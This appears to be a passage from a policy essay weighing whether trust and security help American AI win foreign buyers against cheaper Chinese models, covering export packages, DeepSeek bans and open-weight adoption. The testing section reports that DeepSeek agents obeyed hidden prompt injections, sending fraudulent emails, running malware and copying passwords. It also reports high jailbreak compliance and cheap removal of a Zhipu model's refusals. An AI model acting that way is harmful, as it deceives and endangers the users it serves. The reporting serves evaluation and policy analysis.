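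The administration had earlier set a slightly firmer goal. Its AI Action Plan, quoted in IAPS's *Promoting the Stack*, aimed for deals that meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". Under the call for proposals, officials consider security as one of several factors when deciding what is in the national interest, and they use no fixed scoring formula.

The rules on origin are stricter. Americans must own at least 51% of the company that owns the model, with some flexibility for open-weight models, and no member of the group can be based in or controlled from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. So "trusted" in this program mostly means "not Chinese". This helps buyers who worry about Chinese spying, but by Spence's test the designation isn't a signal of care, because a careless American developer meets the ownership rule as easily as a careful one.

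David Wade, a former chief of staff at the US State Department, and Courtney Manning of the American Security Project, a think tank, argue in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity can be America’s secret weapon in the AI race* that "trust and security can be America's biggest differentiators". American security companies face attacks every day and liability when they fail, and the United States accounts for about 40% of the world's spending on cybersecurity, compared with about 3% for China. Wade and Manning also think American requirements to disclose flaws and report incidents are hard for Chinese suppliers to match.

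The point about disclosure is the best of these, because buyers can't punish failures they never hear about. Spending is a poor measure of security, since a country that suffers more attacks also has to spend more. Wade and Manning write that governments and businesses prefer American cloud and security services to subsidised Chinese ones, but that high costs often get in the way, in which case the preference is only a stated one. One of their main proposals is export financing, which would make American products cheaper but not safer.

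### What America has sold

The program received 78 applications by the end of June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The Commerce Department chose the first 33 packages on November 16, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). (The administration now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.) Salesforce, for example, is offering AI agents that run on its own American cloud infrastructure. US diplomats will show the packages to foreign buyers as a "menu", and the chosen companies get faster reviews of their export licences.

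The list of 33 shows which companies want to sell abroad and which ones the government is willing to promote. It doesn't show that anyone has bought a package, since applicants didn't need to name a buyer. In June, *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) had already urged the administration not to use the program to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. If the administration does so, even a long list of sales won't show that they were due to trust.

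In the largest recent deal, the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed in late November to allow the export of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American semiconductors to Qatar (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Qatar may well trust American suppliers, but the best AI chips are American designs and China makes far fewer of its own, so the deal would look much the same even if Qatar had not considered security.

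### Which governments restricted DeepSeek

The Chinese developer DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when it released R1, a model that came close to the best American models at a much lower price. Governments began restricting its chatbot within days. Fortune (2025) and Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026) list many of the measures, and The News International's *What's going on with DeepSeek bans* explains Taiwan's.

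| Place | When | Measure | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | January 2025 | Privacy regulator ordered a nationwide block | How DeepSeek used personal data |
| Taiwan | February 2025 | Ban for public-sector workers and key infrastructure | National security |
| Australia | February 2025 | Ban on government devices | "Unacceptable" risk, according to its intelligence service |
| South Korea | February 2025 | Block on government devices, then a halt to new downloads | Collection of users' data |
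| India | February 2025 | Finance ministry asked its staff to avoid DeepSeek and ChatGPT | Confidential documents |
| Germany | June 2025 | Data protection authority asked Apple and Google to remove the app | Data safety |
| Czech Republic | July 2025 | Ban on DeepSeek's services in public administration | Data security |

Several American states, including Texas and New York, also banned DeepSeek on their own devices, according to GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek*. The common worry was that the company stores users' information on servers in China, as its privacy policy states. India was unusual in treating the American chatbot as the same kind of risk.

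The Czech cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, gave the fullest reason in its *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek*. It argued that anyone assessing a product's security has to consider "the legal environment" it comes from as well as the technology, because a company has to obey the laws of its home country. That is sensible, since good encryption doesn't help if the state can order the company to hand over the data. But it weakens the incentive that a race to the top needs. Much of the objection would remain however careful DeepSeek became, because it can't change Chinese law, while an American company avoids the objection without improving its security.

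### What the public testers found

The restrictions mostly concerned data, but government testers have also looked at how Chinese models behave. NIST compared DeepSeek's models with American ones in September 2025. In its tests of prompt injection, agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to obey hidden instructions. In a simulated environment, the DeepSeek agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and copied out users' passwords. When the researchers made plainly malicious requests using a common trick for getting past safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of them and the American models with 8%.

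These gaps are large enough to matter to any buyer, and because they are in the model itself, they remain when a company runs it on its own servers. But the results are more than a year old, and developers in both countries have released several generations of models since. NIST is also part of the Commerce Department, which runs the export program. Its results may be accurate, but a buyer in Brazil or Indonesia could reasonably want results from a tester whose parent department isn't promoting one country's products.

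More recently, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China wrote in a joint report on Chinese AI that NIST considered a model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. An American developer had found that the model could build complete cyberattacks on its own, about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The Zhipu model normally refused about 95% of harmful requests. Spending $4,400 could cut the refusal rate to between 3% and 6%, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the committees' findings, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

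An American or French open-weight model of similar ability would pose a similar problem, because anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it.

South Korea has probably suffered from this already. Over a few days in September and October 2026, attackers broke into several of its largest banks and other financial institutions. The committees cite public reports that the attackers used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. South Korea had kept DeepSeek off its officials' computers, but criminals could still download the model. The banks were harmed by a product that somebody else had chosen, which is the externality problem.

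### Where people use DeepSeek

Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's share of AI use by country in its *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026). The figures below come from two news reports on that study, ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek’s AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) and Coinlive's *China Surges Ahead In AI Race With DeepSeek*.

| Country | DeepSeek's estimated share |
|---|---|
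| China | 89% |
| Belarus | 56% |
| Cuba | 49% |
| Russia | 43% |
| Ethiopia | 18% |
| Zimbabwe | 17% |

DeepSeek's share stayed low in North America and Europe, where many of the restrictions were. That fits the American argument about trust, but Europeans may have kept using ChatGPT because they already knew it. Microsoft didn't compare use in each country before and after a restriction.

DeepSeek's highest shares are even less informative. American companies either don't offer their services or face limits in Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, so DeepSeek had little competition there. Belarus and Cuba also had few AI users, so its share of about half in each was a small number of people.

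Africa is a fairer test. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* (2026) attributes DeepSeek's spread mainly to its free chatbot and open licence. Huawei has also promoted the chatbot, and it was often the default on phones from Chinese makers. Using a phone's default chatbot doesn't show that someone has compared privacy policies. Microsoft sells a competing product, and its president, Brad Smith, complained that subsidies let Chinese companies undercut American ones. Even so, Microsoft's figures suggest that more than 80% of AI use in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe went to suppliers other than DeepSeek.

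Shares of chatbot use also leave out much of the use of DeepSeek's models, because companies download them and build them into other products. NIST found that downloads of the models from sharing sites rose nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, when most of the restrictions in the first table appeared. Alibaba's Qwen models had spread even further. Developers had published more than 100,000 modified versions by March 2026, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops*, which attributes the worldwide uptake of Chinese AI to low prices and open code.

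Chinese models typically cost about a fifth as much as foreign ones, according to an estimate by SuperCLUE, a Chinese group that ranks AI models, cited in The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source, Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025). Most leading American models are closed and customers pay for access, so American developers still earn far more revenue directly from their models than Chinese developers do, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Customers who want the most capable model will pay for it, but those who want a good enough one at a low price often choose a Chinese model.

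### American companies that chose Chinese models

The House committees found that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. During the seven-month investigation, committee staff took documents or briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. All three are based in San Francisco, where trust in American technology should win customers if it can win them anywhere.

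Airbnb uses versions of Qwen for customer support. One assistant handles about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash told the committees that it had made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models, defining this as at least $5,000 in computing costs. Anysphere built its main model, Composer 2, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public found out only after an outside developer recognised the Moonshot model.

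Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States, so its customers' messages don't go to Alibaba. Airbnb and DoorDash had never paid a Chinese developer or signed an agreement with one. They had kept user data from going to China, the concern that led so many governments to restrict DeepSeek's chatbot, and then chose on price and quality. This is good for Airbnb's guests, but it gives Alibaba no reason to make Qwen harder to misuse.

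Anysphere's case shows a weakness in choosing AI products by country. A programmer who bought Cursor because it was American had no easy way to know that a Chinese company had trained the underlying model. The committees want a standard for tracing where models come from and an "AI bill of materials" listing a product's components, so that buyers can find out.

The two chairmen, both Republicans, compare this with Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese makers of telephone equipment. Congress heard a warning about them in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying because the equipment was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that takes a hard line on China, says companies will "as always,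 ignore security and safety issues" to save money up front.

The comparison with Huawei is only partly apt. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. It is much less locked in than the Justice Department was with Microsoft. The committees' argument about future lock-in is stronger. They report that researchers at a Chinese state academy described a strategy of cheap exports followed by "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", and that some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

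In one of their headline findings, the committees also concede that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative "at the price and performance the market demands". The highest American entry in the ranking they used came tenth, behind six Chinese models, and Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads on the leading site. Downloads are free, which is one reason this share is so much higher than the tiny Chinese share of spending in Menlo's survey. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) likewise treats the choice between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones as the problem to solve. So the committees don't expect trust to bring these customers back without lower prices.

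Congress is considering a bill that would promote American open models while publicising the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). This publicity would give buyers more information, but it would give American developers no reason to make their own models safer, just as a crash-test programme that tested only foreign cars would give domestic carmakers no reason to improve.

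### Amazon's cheaper American model

Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for coding and AI agents, on December 1, 2026. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) describes it as a pitch to businesses that want an American alternative to Chinese models. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, but Ergo cost a tenth as much.

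Whether that is a bargain depends on what a failed task costs. Ergo averaged $1.41 per task and Opus about $14. Over 100 tasks, a company using Ergo saves about $1,270 but gets about 20 more failures. It saves money overall if finding and fixing each extra failure costs less than about $64, which at many companies pays for less than an hour of an engineer's time. Ergo therefore suits work that a program can check, but is a poor choice where an unnoticed mistake is expensive.

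Chinese models remain strong competition. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot AI, passed 59% of the tasks in Amazon's test at $1.58 each, so Ergo was slightly cheaper and better. But Amazon designed that test, and Kimi beat Ergo by 78% to 74% on the public test DeepSWE and by 63% to 46% on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

Amazon (2026) advertises Ergo's speed, its price and the control it gives customers, who had told the company that open weights "put them in control of their AI". Because customers value control more, Amazon is giving up the ability to watch for misuse, an advantage that a trusted closed supplier might claim. The Rundown AI adds that an American origin doesn't guarantee security or uninterrupted access. It does protect American buyers from the risk that Washington restricts a Chinese supplier and they have to find a replacement.

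### What foreign buyers mean by trust

Ministries and banks outside the United States and China decide whether to trust an AI supplier largely by where their data go, who can read them, and whether a foreign government can cut off the service. They can have doubts about the United States on all three.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities order American companies to hand over data they control, even if the data are stored abroad. In June 2025, a French senator asked Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the US government without France's agreement. He said he couldn't, but that it had never happened. Storing data in Paris therefore doesn't fully determine who can read them. The American legal process gives more protection than the Chinese one, with independent courts and published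 rules, but the Czech agency's argument about a supplier's home country applies to both.

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic could not restore until July 1. Customers that had built their work on those models lost access for 19 days, however much they trusted Anthropic. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) covers both episodes and describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although Trump's order that month disclaims any licensing requirement.

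A foreign company can earn more with an American model than with a local one even if Washington sometimes interrupts the service. Suppose the company earns 100 a day with the best American model and could earn 80 a day with a local one. If the American service were interrupted for 19 days every year, the company would earn 34,600 a year with it, against 29,200 with the local model. The local model is the better choice only if each day of interruption also costs the company more than 284 in disruption. An advertising agency wouldn't lose that much, but a hospital that had built the model into its emergency care might. A company that keeps the local model ready as a fallback would lose only 20 for each day of interruption, or 380 a year. So for most businesses the sensible reaction to June is to have a second supplier. Governments worry more about a long cut-off during a political dispute,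 when they may need the fallback for years.

On November 15, the day before Commerce named its 33 packages, its Bureau of Industry and Security also extended export controls to people who use advanced American chips remotely through data centres in other countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule requires licences for five more countries. The United States has good reasons to keep its chips from hostile armies, but a foreign buyer sees a supplier that added conditions to the use of its products the day before promoting them.

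China offers no better guarantee of continued access. The House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A model that a company has already downloaded would keep working, though, which makes open weights attractive to buyers who trust neither government.

| Buyer's question | DeepSeek's app | American model used over the internet | Open-weight model on the buyer's own servers |
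|---|---|---|---|
| Where do the data go? | Servers in China | The supplier's data centres, sometimes in the buyer's region | They stay with the buyer |
| Which foreign government could demand them from the supplier? | China | The United States | None, because the supplier doesn't have them |
| Can a foreign government cut off supply? | Yes | Yes, as in June 2026 | It can block new versions, but not one already downloaded |
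| Can the developer correct the model or shut out a criminal? | Yes | Yes | No |

Most discussions of trust between countries leave out the last question, though it may be the most important one for the public. The open-weight model that does best on the other three questions does worst on this one.

### Europe pays for independence

Technological sovereignty means being able to run important technology without depending on foreign companies or governments. European leaders now treat it as a reason to spend public money. At a meeting in Dublin on November 13, 2026, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories" (large computing centres) for about €30 billion. She put the cost of technological sovereignty as a whole at €500 billion or more, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026).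 The EU's envoy for industrial AI wants Europe to have 15% of the world's computing capacity by 2030, according to EUbusiness's *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (2026).

This is the strongest evidence that buyers will pay for trust of some kind. It's also evidence against the American claim, since Europe is a long-standing ally and would be spending the money partly to depend less on American suppliers. Europe would still be partly dependent if the centres run on American chips, because Washington could refuse to sell it the next generation, although switching off the chips already installed would be much harder.

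European models also lag behind. Amazon ran Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, on the same tests as Ergo. It scored 59% on DeepSWE, compared with 74% for Ergo and 78% for Kimi. Amazon competes with Mistral, so it has an interest in the result, but the gap is wide. A European ministry that wants control over its AI can get a more capable model by downloading a Chinese one and running it in Europe. A buyer who cares most about sovereignty has no clear reason to prefer the American supplier, or even the European one.

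The American program partly allows for this. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply the main hardware or the AI model in a package for its own country. The program calls such a company a National Champion Enterprise. Officials evidently expect some governments to refuse a wholly American package.

### Local control without a safer model

Competition over data and control has already changed some products. In April 2025, Microsoft promised European customers to challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland so that European partners could keep the services running if it lost. Amazon opened a separate European cloud in January 2026, with its own infrastructure in Germany and staff who live in the EU. Neither measure would have kept Anthropic's models available that June, but both addressed worries that customers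 had expressed, and both were expensive enough to be believable signals.

Customers could push for these changes because they would suffer from a leak or a cut-off themselves. But a model running on Amazon's German servers is no better at refusing to help with a biological weapon than the same model in Virginia, and a ministry that keeps its documents at home learns nothing about how the model was trained to behave.

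Local control can even make misuse easier, because developers cannot repair or withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. If buyers in many countries move to open-weight models to escape both Washington and Beijing, criminals will have the same models, and stripping Zhipu's safeguards cost only $4,400.

Open-weight models can also have safety advantages. A company that runs one itself can test it thoroughly, add its own filters and keep records that no foreign supplier sees. Independent researchers can also examine it in ways that closed developers don't allow. Airbnb could make its version of Qwen safer for guests than the original, and has good reason to try, but its changes wouldn't affect the copies that hackers download.

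### When foreign rules changed a product

The clearest cases of developers changing their practices to reach a foreign market involve regulators. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, nearly two years before it acted against DeepSeek. OpenAI restored the service about a month later, after it explained more clearly how it used personal data, gave Europeans a form to object to its training on their data, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. In South Korea, new downloads of DeepSeek stopped in February 2025 and resumed that April, after the company revised its privacy policy to meet Korean law.

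Both changes protected users' data, as the theory would predict. Another Italian case was more directly about the model's behaviour. In June 2025, the competition authority opened an investigation into whether DeepSeek had failed to warn users that it might produce false information (Claims Journal, *Government Regulators Increase Scrutiny of DeepSeek for Security and Privacy*, 2025). The authority closed the case the following January after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings. Such warnings help users decide how far to rely on the model, though they don't make it more accurate. The case also shows that a Chinese developer will change its product for a foreign government, a point often missing from the argument about national trust.

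Among foreign markets, the European Union has gone furthest in regulating AI safety. Its AI Act applies to anyone who sells a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the developer is based, and its code of practice from July 2025 offers developers a way to show that they comply. The code's safety chapter requires developers of the most powerful models to assess risks such as help with biological weapons and loss of control, and to report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the Act.

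A company can sign without changing its model, and xAI still got an F in the AI Safety Index a year later. But the threat of losing access to the European market led companies to cover catastrophic risks in their paperwork, even though their customers had never mentioned them. There is no clear public case of a developer making its model behave more safely to win a contract abroad, and the Pentagon, the best-documented government customer, wanted fewer limits.
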